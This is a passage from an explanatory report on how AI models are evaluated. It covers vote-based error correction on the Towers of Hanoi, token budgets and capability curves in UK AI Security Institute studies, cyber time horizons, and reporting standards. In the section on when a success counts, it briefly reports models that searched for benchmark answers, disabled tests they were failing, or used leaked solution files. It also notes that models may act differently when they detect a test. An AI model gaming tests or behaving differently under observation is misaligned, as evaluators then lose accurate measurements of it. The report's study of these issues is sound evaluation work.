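With p = 0.999 and a required lead of k = 3, the wrong answer wins about one in a billion decisions. Over a million moves, the chance of even one wrong decision is about 0.1%. Requiring a lead of four would divide the error rate by about another thousand, which would keep the risk at about 0.1% over a billion moves. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks don't need many more votes per move.

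Voting after every move is essential because it removes a mistake before the next move builds on it. If the model wrote 10,000 moves in one reply at 99.9% accuracy per move, only about one reply in 22,000 would be perfect. The software would almost never receive two matching correct replies, let alone enough for a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

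### Mistakes that replies share

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and not all of them were. The researchers first estimated the error rate on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and in two separate runs the model never got the same move wrong twice. In the full puzzle, however, some moves were unusually difficult, including step 10,241, which needed 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some replies the model read the list the wrong way round and took disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, where disk 2 was on top. Two groups of wrong replies contained this same illegal move but gave the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as separate answers. The vote would have been closer if they had matched.

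Discarding bad replies helped most with these shared mistakes. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were right about 90% of the time, compared with roughly 99.9% for shorter ones. In one example, the model considered moving disk 2 while disk 1 was on top of it. It found that this left several legal moves when the strategy should have left only one, and repeated its reasoning until it hit a limit of 2,048 tokens. It wrote "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think", but didn't find the mistake when it rechecked.

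Badly formatted replies were also more likely to be wrong. When the researchers used software that repaired the format and kept the answer, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent mistakes would produce. Discarding those replies reduced the number. Benchmark testers often do the opposite, trying to recover an answer from a badly formatted reply so that the model isn't marked down for a technicality. Here a new reply cost very little, and bad formatting helped identify answers that were likely to be wrong.

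### Does the credit go to the model or the system?

GPT-4.1 mini chose each of the million moves, but people supplied the strategy, divided the task into single moves and decided what information each call would receive. The software kept track of the position, counted the votes and checked that each reply still contained all 20 disks. It didn't check whether the moves were legal or compare them with the known solution. Almost all the error correction therefore came from comparing the model's own replies, without outside feedback on which were right.

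The result shows that a small model can follow a simple rule very accurately when each call contains only what it needs, but not that the model could have found the rule, divided up the task or kept going by itself. Meyerson and colleagues likewise describe their experiment as a test of execution, meaning how well a model carries out a plan, not of the insight needed to make one.

The experiment also helps to explain Apple's results. Meyerson and colleagues found that for several models, the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. Of the proprietary models they tested, o3-mini had the lowest error rate, but it collapsed like the others in Apple's experiment, where it had to write the whole solution in one answer. A single move is evidently no harder with a large tower than with a small one. The difficulty comes from planning and writing hundreds of moves in one go,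 with each move depending on those before it.

The contrast also makes it less surprising that giving models the algorithm didn't help in Apple's experiment. Apple's prompt contained a recursive procedure, which calls itself on smaller and smaller stacks. Anyone following it by hand has to remember which part of which stack they are working on, with up to as many levels to track as there are disks. MAKER's strategy needs only the previous move and the current position, so a simpler rule of this kind might have helped.

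The two sides of the argument also want to know different things. Chan asks why anyone should judge a model alone when even ordinary chat apps let it run code. It can then solve the puzzle in seconds by writing a short program. Shojaee and colleagues answer that this would show nothing about the model's own ability to follow logical steps, just as a calculator would defeat the purpose of some mathematics exams. In Willison (2025), *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the programmer Simon Willison cares only about whether the models are useful. Apple's test mainly shows how models perform when no tool is available, or when they have to keep track of a long task in their own text.

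It isn't clear how widely MAKER's method would work outside puzzles. People or software must be able to split the task into small steps, and at each step the model must give the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Software must also be able to compare the answers, which is easy for a disk and two pegs but hard for a paragraph of a report or a change to a program. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini split the problems as well as solve them. Separate calls to the model broke each problem into simpler ones, solved them and combined the results, with votes along the way. As the researchers raised the number of votes required, the system reached a perfect score on pairs of five-digit numbers and about 95% on pairs of six-digit numbers.

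## Token budgets in tests of AI agents: the UK AI Security Institute's experiments

MAKER made over three million calls to a small model to solve one puzzle, and hardly any testers would pay for that in a benchmark. They usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, steps or minutes, which keeps costs down and treats every model alike. These limits used to do little harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, explained why in a March 2026 post, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Many older models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake, so they got stuck early and a larger budget didn't help. But from November 2025 on, new models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size.

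In June 2026 the Institute's researchers published a much broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested three Claude Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro involve software. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. On HealthBench, models reply to medical queries and another model marks the replies against criteria written by doctors.

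The researchers also included earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests. One is a suite of 71 self-contained tasks, and the other, The Last Ones, is a single long exercise on a simulated company network. In all, the study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run.

### What the tokens pay for

These budgets count everything a model reads as well as everything it writes. At each step, the harness sends the model the record of its work so far, so an agent can use 100,000 tokens on a step in which it writes one short command. In one run in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), the record grew to 164,000 tokens while the model wrote a few hundred tokens at a time. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 steps on SWE-Bench Pro use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step. At that rate, a budget of 2.5 million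 tokens allows about 39 steps, and 50 million allows about 780.

An agent may use only a small part of its token budget to solve the problem. *Transect* (2026) breaks down the token use of one agent that produced a research paper. Working out solutions took about 22,000 tokens, while the helper agents that handled citations used about 5 million.

McFadyen and colleagues combined their larger budgets with two other aids. Whenever the record of the run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary so that it didn't run out of room. It could also submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, a standard message invited it to improve the answer or try another approach. The run ended early if a separate model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. Reasoning effort stayed high throughout, so changes in that setting don't explain the gain.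 The researchers never switched the summaries off, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain depended on them.

### The capability curve

For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first handed in a right answer. The capability curve then gives the share of runs that succeed within any budget T:

S(T) = (runs solved within T tokens) / (all runs)

On its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Over that range the curve is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the budget:

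S(T) = a + b log₂ T

Here b is the gain per doubling, and a sets the height of the line. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens multiplies it by 20, which is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 doublings.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Because the gain per doubling stays the same, going from 25 to 50 million tokens adds as many points as going from 2.5 to 5 million, but takes ten times as many extra tokens.

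The line must eventually flatten because success can't exceed 100%, and many curves flatten long before that. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as level if it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. The curves for all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens on the suite of 71 cyber tasks, while all six on HealthBench had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

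METR (2026) points out a weakness of curves like these. The testers take the results for small budgets from runs that had a large budget. An agent given a small budget from the start might plan its work differently, as a person would with a day instead of a week, and METR doesn't know how big this effect is.

### How much the usual budgets missed

The next table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the one in the study. Where the usual budget varies, the table gives the top of the range. The last column shows the average gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

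| Benchmark | Usual budget | Study's budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets above their usual levels would improve scores little on the two software benchmarks. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but Terminal-Bench scores rose little mainly because the budget grew by less than half a doubling. Per doubling, they rose faster than scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

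The starting token budget also explains why other AISI figures for the same benchmarks look much larger. AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Many published tests of Terminal-Bench allow only about 1 million tokens, so the 25% figure is the relevant one for them.

AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little where it gets weak or no feedback. HealthBench fits this explanation, since a model can't check medical advice by generating more text. But the flat curve may have other causes. GPT-4o mini marked the replies, and its scores often differed from those of two stronger models by more than 0.2, where full marks are 1. Marking this imprecise could easily hide a small improvement.

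### A model's own judgement and outside feedback

In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model received only the message "Your answer has been saved" after each answer. In the other half it learned whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct one. These are the gains in percentage points from handing in more than one answer:

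| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. The first answer was right about 24% of the time both with and without feedback, but the share of runs that eventually contained a right answer rose from about 33% without feedback to about 50% with it. The effect on SWE-Bench Pro was smaller but also statistically significant. The effects on the other three benchmarks were not significant.

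Without feedback, 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Being told that an answer is wrong gives the model a reason to try another and rules out one possibility. With feedback, the model needed 13 answers to reach 90% of the total gain. So part of the improvement comes from eliminating wrong answers, which ordinary users can't help the model do because they have no answer key.

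The gains without feedback are also larger than such a user would see. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any answer in it was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so extra answers could raise a score but never lower it. Huang and colleagues used a stricter test in 2023, counting only each model's final answer, and found that scores fell when models reviewed their answers. When the AISI researchers counted only the first or the last answer in each run, most scores dropped. Scores on HealthBench dropped the most, because models often reached a good reply and then made it worse.

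SWE-Bench Pro was the exception, because models that found a correct solution kept it. This is good evidence that models can now improve their own work without a grader, although agents on that benchmark can run code, so they get external information about whether a program works even when nobody tells them their score.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests how well agents organise scattered information. GPT-5.6 Terra did each task three times. Combining the three results by consensus lowered the average score by 0.2 points, and a majority vote raised it by 0.5, at three times the cost. Using the reference answer to pick the best of the three raised it by 4.5 points. The runs therefore included better results, but neither way of combining them achieved a similar gain.

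### One long run or ten short ones

A tester can also split a budget among several fresh attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run on the full budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised success from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. The gain was 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.8 points each on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath.

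Splitting the token budget across ten runs suits short questions, because a tenth of the budget is plenty for an answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs overtook one long run only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, since an agent must do a lot of work before it has anything to submit. The newest models gained less from fresh attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with a single long run. All these figures assume that someone can recognise the right answer among the ten.

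### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared how long a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The token cost rose with human time according to a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^γ

The fitted exponent γ was roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With γ = 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures rise much faster than the fitted exponent implies, so they are only a loose guide.

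Under a fixed token cap, models can make a full attempt at short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's suite of shorter cyber tasks, models solved about 8% only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. A lower cap would have made all of these tasks appear to be beyond the models' abilities.

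This may also explain why the capability curve is logarithmic. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks that take one to two hours, two to four hours, and four to eight hours. Each doubling of the budget then puts roughly the same number of new tasks within reach. If so, the gain per doubling depends partly on which tasks the testers chose, and readers can't assume that the same model would show the same gain on another benchmark.

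For individual tasks, human time only loosely predicts token use. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the suite's six longest tasks on every try under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It solved the sixth on every try only after AISI removed the cap. Each of these tasks takes a person at least eight hours. At the rate of The Last Ones, 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, the cap would stop anything longer than 100 minutes.

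### Time horizons

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, based on how long they take a skilled person rather than the model. METR's standard version is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, while AISI's recent cyber estimates use an 80% success rate. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

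To estimate a horizon, researchers fit an S-shaped curve to a model's results on tasks of many lengths. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (t / h)^β equals ¼. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so two published horizons are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

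Comparisons of time horizons also have to use the same token budget. AISI estimates that for the leading models of mid-2026, the 80% horizon on cyber tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months at the lower budget. At that pace, going from 2 to 14 hours would take about 13 months, so raising the budget can look like a year of progress.

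The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the estimate extends the fitted curve past the last data point. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few of those have a timed human attempt. In May, AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate", and it kept the cap partly for that reason. The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's results on the longest tasks. It may fit the general trend better than it fits the strongest model.

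The research firm Lyptus found a similar effect in its own study with ten security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts the 50% horizon of the best models in that study at about three hours, with 2 million tokens per task. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the same work, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran the tasks it had failed with 10 million tokens. This comparison overstates the effect of the larger budget, because the model also got a second try at those tasks.

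### A steeper trend

A larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's article on the July post gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

Even the slower of these trends is much faster than the doubling every 4.7 months (about 143 days) that AISI had previously found with the same low cap. The earlier estimate covers models since late 2024, while the newer ones cover a single year that includes some unusually strong releases. The choice of period therefore changed the doubling time about as much as the budget did. Each trend is also based on a handful of models, and these results are not a reason to expect the horizon to keep doubling every six weeks.

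The trend is steeper because newer models do more with extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues looked at whether newer models solve harder tasks, succeed more often on tasks within their reach, or use fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the chance that a model could solve a typical problem at least twice rose by an estimated 63 percentage points between the oldest and the newest model. It rose by 49 points on the suite of cyber tasks but by only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models were also more consistent on every benchmark except HealthBench.

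Reductions in token use were less consistent. On the 27 cyber tasks that every model could solve, the newest model used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, but the researchers found no clear reduction on Humanity's Last Exam.

AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, as may the cases where agents solved a task at lower effort but failed it at higher effort. Still, a new model with a higher average score may do worse than the old one on the particular task someone needs it for.

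### When extra tokens bought little

In January 2026, government testers from eight countries and the European Commission published *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which had a less encouraging result for large budgets. Testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of cybersecurity tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode has 79 easier ones. Each model tried every task ten times with up to 2.5 million tokens. The testers then raised the limit to 5 million, except for Model F on Cybench, and used the records to work out how each model would have done with smaller budgets.

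Both models' performance levelled off before 1 million tokens. Model E solved only about 10% of its Cybench runs. About 81% of its failures there ended at the token limit, but doubling the limit made almost no difference. In 29% of the runs examined, Model E called the same tool with exactly the same input at least three times in a row. Model F usually ended its attempts long before reaching the limit.

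Some tasks may also have been impossible in the form the agents received them, whatever the token budget. An automated review of the InterCode runs found that in about half of the runs, agents had tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. Almost every hard task also had problems with internet access.

In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, a small agent running on local computers had to build circuit simulations. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, it succeeded in 1 of 48 runs, and in the failures it used up its tokens before writing anything. With a limit of 230,000, it succeeded in 32 of 62. Each solved task also took much less energy because fewer runs failed. The limit stated in the prompt didn't explain the improvement, since the agent passed all four runs in which the prompt still gave the old limit but the software allowed the new one.

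When an agent fails after reaching its token limit, the limit may or may not be the cause. Testers can check by repeating some of the failed runs with a larger budget, and a few with the original budget to see how often a repeat succeeds by chance.

The flat result on Cybench is probably due more to the two models than to the tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested other models on the same benchmark, and their success generally rose with the budget, though unevenly. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained almost nothing, but the limit on its run was too low to leave much room for improvement. The paper also tested defensive work, in which agents search security records for evidence of an intrusion. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on that test with about a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used.

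More tokens may also fail to help when an agent has chosen the wrong approach. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve other models by training them. Extra tokens produced clear gains on school arithmetic and simple programming. On AIME 2025, about 14 million more tokens raised the score by one problem, which could easily be chance. The agents had used them to refine their original strategy instead of looking for a better one.

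### Who would use a larger budget

The reliability of a low-budget score depends on how much the model's users can afford to spend. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Someone with a serious reason to misuse a model would be unlikely to stop at 2.5 million tokens to save a few dollars. In tests of dangerous abilities, a failure at that budget is therefore falsely reassuring if scores are still rising as the budget grows.

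Such a person could also make many short attempts. In AISI's example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens, 25 short runs use as many tokens as one run of 50 million. If every run had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

That is far better than the 30% for one long run. But a 5% average could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the other 19, in which case repeating short runs would not help. Testers can distinguish these cases only if they run each task several times and publish results by task.

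A test with a low token budget reflects real use better when users work under a similar limit. A company that stops its agents at 2 million tokens and never retries should look at the score for 2 million tokens. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) similarly argues that high-compute results help researchers find a model's upper limit, while most people who use agents care as much about the cost of an answer as about the answer itself.

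For them, AISI recommends cost per success, a measure proposed by the security company Irregular, its partner in the March study. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish anything, falls as successes appear, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will never succeed. The budget at the lowest point is the most economical, but it doesn't show the most a model can do.

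A small budget is enough for HealthBench, where 16,000 tokens gave nearly the same score as 10 million. But AISI counted the best of several replies, whereas a patient who asks a chatbot one question reads the first. A realistic test would keep the small budget and score only the first reply.

Testers have to pay for large budgets too. At $10 a run, five runs on each of the 71 cyber tasks would cost $3,550 per model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA-Diamond, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. The trials didn't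 cover long agent tasks, where testers can usually afford only a few repeats anyway.

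## What an evaluator should report, and how to read a single example

Readers can account for a small token budget or a low effort setting only if the evaluator reports it. Several public bodies and research groups have published guidance on what to disclose, most of it voluntary and some of it still in draft.

### Existing guidance

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. One reply, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), points out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training. In November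 NIST opened comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift usually means how much AI improves people's ability to do a task.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice. The Network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for third-party evaluators, who test models they didn't build.

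*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that companies publish alongside new models. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. The points measure how well a company describes a test, so an honest account of a bad test can still get full marks.

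None of these documents is binding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. According to the International Network, the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must reflect the model rather than a flaw in the test, it must hold outside the test, and someone else must be able to get it again. Reproducing a result requires knowing the effort setting and the token limit, so evaluators arguably have to disclose both, at least to whoever checks the work.

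STREAM and the Network's guidance differ in what they ask evaluators to report:

| Condition | McCaslin and colleagues | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version, and whether it is the one released | Version and hosting company |
| Reasoning effort | Not named | Report it with the results |
| Token or time limit | Needed only for full credit | Not listed separately |
| Tools | Tools and harness | Refers agent tests to other documents |
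| Number of tries | Number of runs, with a measure of uncertainty | Number of tries and how they were combined |
| Failed runs | How far refusals affected the result | Keep full logs and sort failures by cause |

Under STREAM, a company can earn half a point for describing its elicitation without reporting its token limit. The Network's guidance does better on reasoning effort, but it doesn't cover agent tests, where token limits have mattered most, or the interpretation of results. Neither document specifies whether a truncated run should count as wrong.

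McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve over the amount of computation, stating the test procedure in full, and comparing old and new models over the same range of budgets. Published limits were given in output tokens, turns or hours, so the researchers had to convert them to a common unit before comparing them. For example, they converted Terminal-Bench's limit of 3.3 hours to about 7.3 million tokens. An evaluator should therefore give the limit in tokens and say whether that count includes the text the model reads.

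*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM standard. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, and all three could be improved. The companies wrote them before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they disclosed without it to follow.

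### When a success counts

If a model solves a task once, it can solve that task under the conditions of that run, unless it had access to the answer or someone picked the success from so many tries that luck could explain it.

Answers can leak during a test or, for famous questions, through the training data. The International Network lists models that searched for benchmark answers online, disabled the tests they were failing, or found solution files left in the test environment. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and using another model to scan the records for cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to gain from extra effort on SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain vanished once the model could no longer reach the official fixes.

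How much picking matters depends on how easy it is to be right by luck. If a guess is right with probability g, the chance that at least one of n guesses is right is

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

On a question with two options, ten random guesses include the right answer 99.9% of the time, so a screenshot of one correct reply from ten attempts is worthless as evidence that the model can do the task. If the answer is a number with a million possible values, a hundred random guesses would include it only about once in 10,000 times, so one correct reply in a hundred is good evidence that the model can sometimes do the task, but also that it usually doesn't.

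Choosing the best of several models raises scores in the same way. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, to find out how well people could do by sending each question to the model best suited to it. The obvious method is to pick the model with the most correct answers out of ten, but some of those models were merely lucky. If the models are in fact equally good, the method overstates their accuracy by roughly

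σ √(2 ln L / G)

where L is the number of models, G is the number of tries each, and σ is the standard deviation of a single try. The error grows slowly with more models and shrinks with more tries. The formula is only approximate for small numbers, but an exact calculation gives a similar picture. If all 21 models have a 50% chance on a question, the best of them will get about eight out of ten on average. In the real data, the inflation reached 8.7%.

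Fowler and colleagues correct for this, but their headline result, that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, assumes a perfect, free judge to pick out the right answer. Most users don't have such a judge.

The same caution applies to one of STREAM's model answers, which describes generating five responses to each question and scoring only the best. This is a reasonable way to look for dangerous abilities, since a single dangerous response can do harm. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores to report in most cases. A reader who sees only the maximum will overestimate what the model typically does. Even if ten runs of a test differ only by chance, the best will be about one and a half standard deviations above the average.

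Evaluators can also pick a success without noticing, by adjusting the prompt until the model does well on the same questions they use for the reported score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompt and settings, and the rest for the final score. On a small benchmark, this makes the final score less precise. Keeping only 25 questions of a 100-question test for the final score raises the standard error from 5 percentage points to 10 when the model scores 50%.

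Even a genuine success may not carry over to other settings. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 97.0% of its AIME problems at the highest effort tested and 7.3% with reasoning off, so the first figure is a poor guide for anyone whose app runs the model without reasoning. A top score at maximum effort shows what a company's model can do, but the company should disclose if its default product uses different settings.

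### What a failure rules out

Saying that a model can do something means that it succeeds under at least one set of conditions, so one clean success proves the claim. A failure shows only that one set of conditions wasn't enough on that occasion. No number of failures can disprove the claim, because an evaluator can't test every possible prompt and budget.

Failures can still be strong evidence, depending on how likely an able model would have been to pass. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that a model can or can't do a task. Let s be the chance that a model with the ability would pass this particular test, and assume that a model without it never would. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

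(1 − s) / (2 − s)

If an evaluator thinks a model has a 50% chance of being able to do a task, how much one failure should lower that probability depends on the test. The figures here assume that a model without the ability always fails. If the test is generous and an able model would pass 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%. If a tight token limit means that an able model would pass only 30% of the time, it falls to 41%, and the evaluator has learned very little. A results table would show a zero in both cases.

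Nobody knows s exactly, but evaluators can get some idea of it. They can check whether the score was still rising at the token limit, or run the test on a model already known to have the ability. The International Network recommends first comparing a small set of results with scores published by the developer or others, because a badly configured host can make a good model fail. The UK's AI Security Institute lists techniques that would raise s, including prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, and a suitable agent harness.

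McCaslin and colleagues want companies to state which scores would count as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose that threshold before running the test. Easy tests work best for this, because a model that does badly on a multiple-choice test that should be much easier than the real task probably can't do the real task either. A model could fail a very hard test and still be able to do the real task.

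Before counting a failure against the model, an evaluator should read the record of the run. If the cause was a crashed program, a prompt missing its last paragraph, or a limit set too low by mistake, the failure doesn't reflect the model's ability, and the evaluator can fix the fault and rerun the task. McFadyen and colleagues reran a task whenever a single response took longer than 90 minutes. Rerunning is fair only if the rule for it is fixed beforehand. Otherwise, an evaluator could bias the score upward by rerunning only failures, or downward by rerunning only suspicious successes.

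McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer it, and someone may find a way around the refusal. The version without safeguards can score lower, as it did on two chemical and biological tests in one of OpenAI's reports, possibly because the training that removed refusals also did some damage to the model's abilities.

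Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The International Network advises reporting cases where a model's output identifies the situation as a test, but notes that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. That possibility makes any result, pass or fail, weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

None of this excuses a failure at default settings. A voter who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot is misinformed, even if the model could have got it right with a larger budget. The company chose the default, usually to save time or money, and it is fair to criticize that choice when higher effort would have prevented the failure. But the failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

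### What to put in the report

The following items would let a reader make these judgements:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Measuring what users get and finding a model's upper limit need different settings |
| Exact model version and test date | A family name covers several sizes, and companies update models |
| App or API, host and active safeguards | The same model can behave differently through each |
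| Reasoning effort | Defaults change from one version to the next |
| Token, step and time limits | A model that ran out of room may not have been wrong |
| Full prompt, tools and harness | They determine what the model can look up, run or check |
| Number of tries and how they were combined | The best of ten tries is much easier to get than ten out of ten |
| Refusals, crashes and truncated runs | Readers can then recalculate the score under another rule |
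| How the evaluator chose the questions and settings | Questions chosen because models fail them exaggerate everyday failure |
| Score at half the limit | It shows whether a larger limit would probably help |
| Margin of error | Small differences may be chance |

The next table shows these items for two examples. The first is Opper's car wash test, which many models failed. The second is AISI's estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, succeeds 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI published much more than this figure, but the table is filled in for a reader who sees only the figure and its cap, as in a short news item. "Missing" means that such a reader couldn't tell.

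| Item | Opper's car wash test | The 16-minute cyber estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | How reliably models answer a simple question | How long a task the model can do |
| Version and date | Model names and month, no dated versions | Model name only |
| Route and safeguards | Opper's gateway; hosts and safeguards not disclosed | Missing |
| Reasoning effort | Providers' defaults; levels not disclosed | Missing |
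| Limits | Not disclosed | 2.5 million tokens |
| Prompt and tools | Question in full, no system prompt; tools not disclosed | Missing |
| Tries | One, then ten more without memory | Missing |
| Failed runs | Not disclosed | Missing |
| Choice of questions | One question, already famous for its failures | Missing |
| Score at half the limit | Not disclosed | Missing |
| Margin of error | Not disclosed | Missing |

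Wunderlich was right to report all 53 models, give the wording of the question, and publish the records of every run for download. The records support the narrow conclusion that a developer who sent the question to GPT-5.2 through Opper's gateway without changing any settings would usually have been told to walk.

Omitting the effort levels does the most harm. OpenAI's documentation gives different defaults for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so with one more column, readers could have seen that the two models' scores might not be comparable. Tools matter too. Perplexity's Sonar models are built around web search, and they cited studies from the US Environmental Protection Agency, so "defaults for everyone" may have given some models a search engine and others none. The results also list Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, once with the label "EU". It scored four out of ten in one row and two in the other. Chance is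 easily enough to explain that gap, but the page has no explanation of what the label changed.

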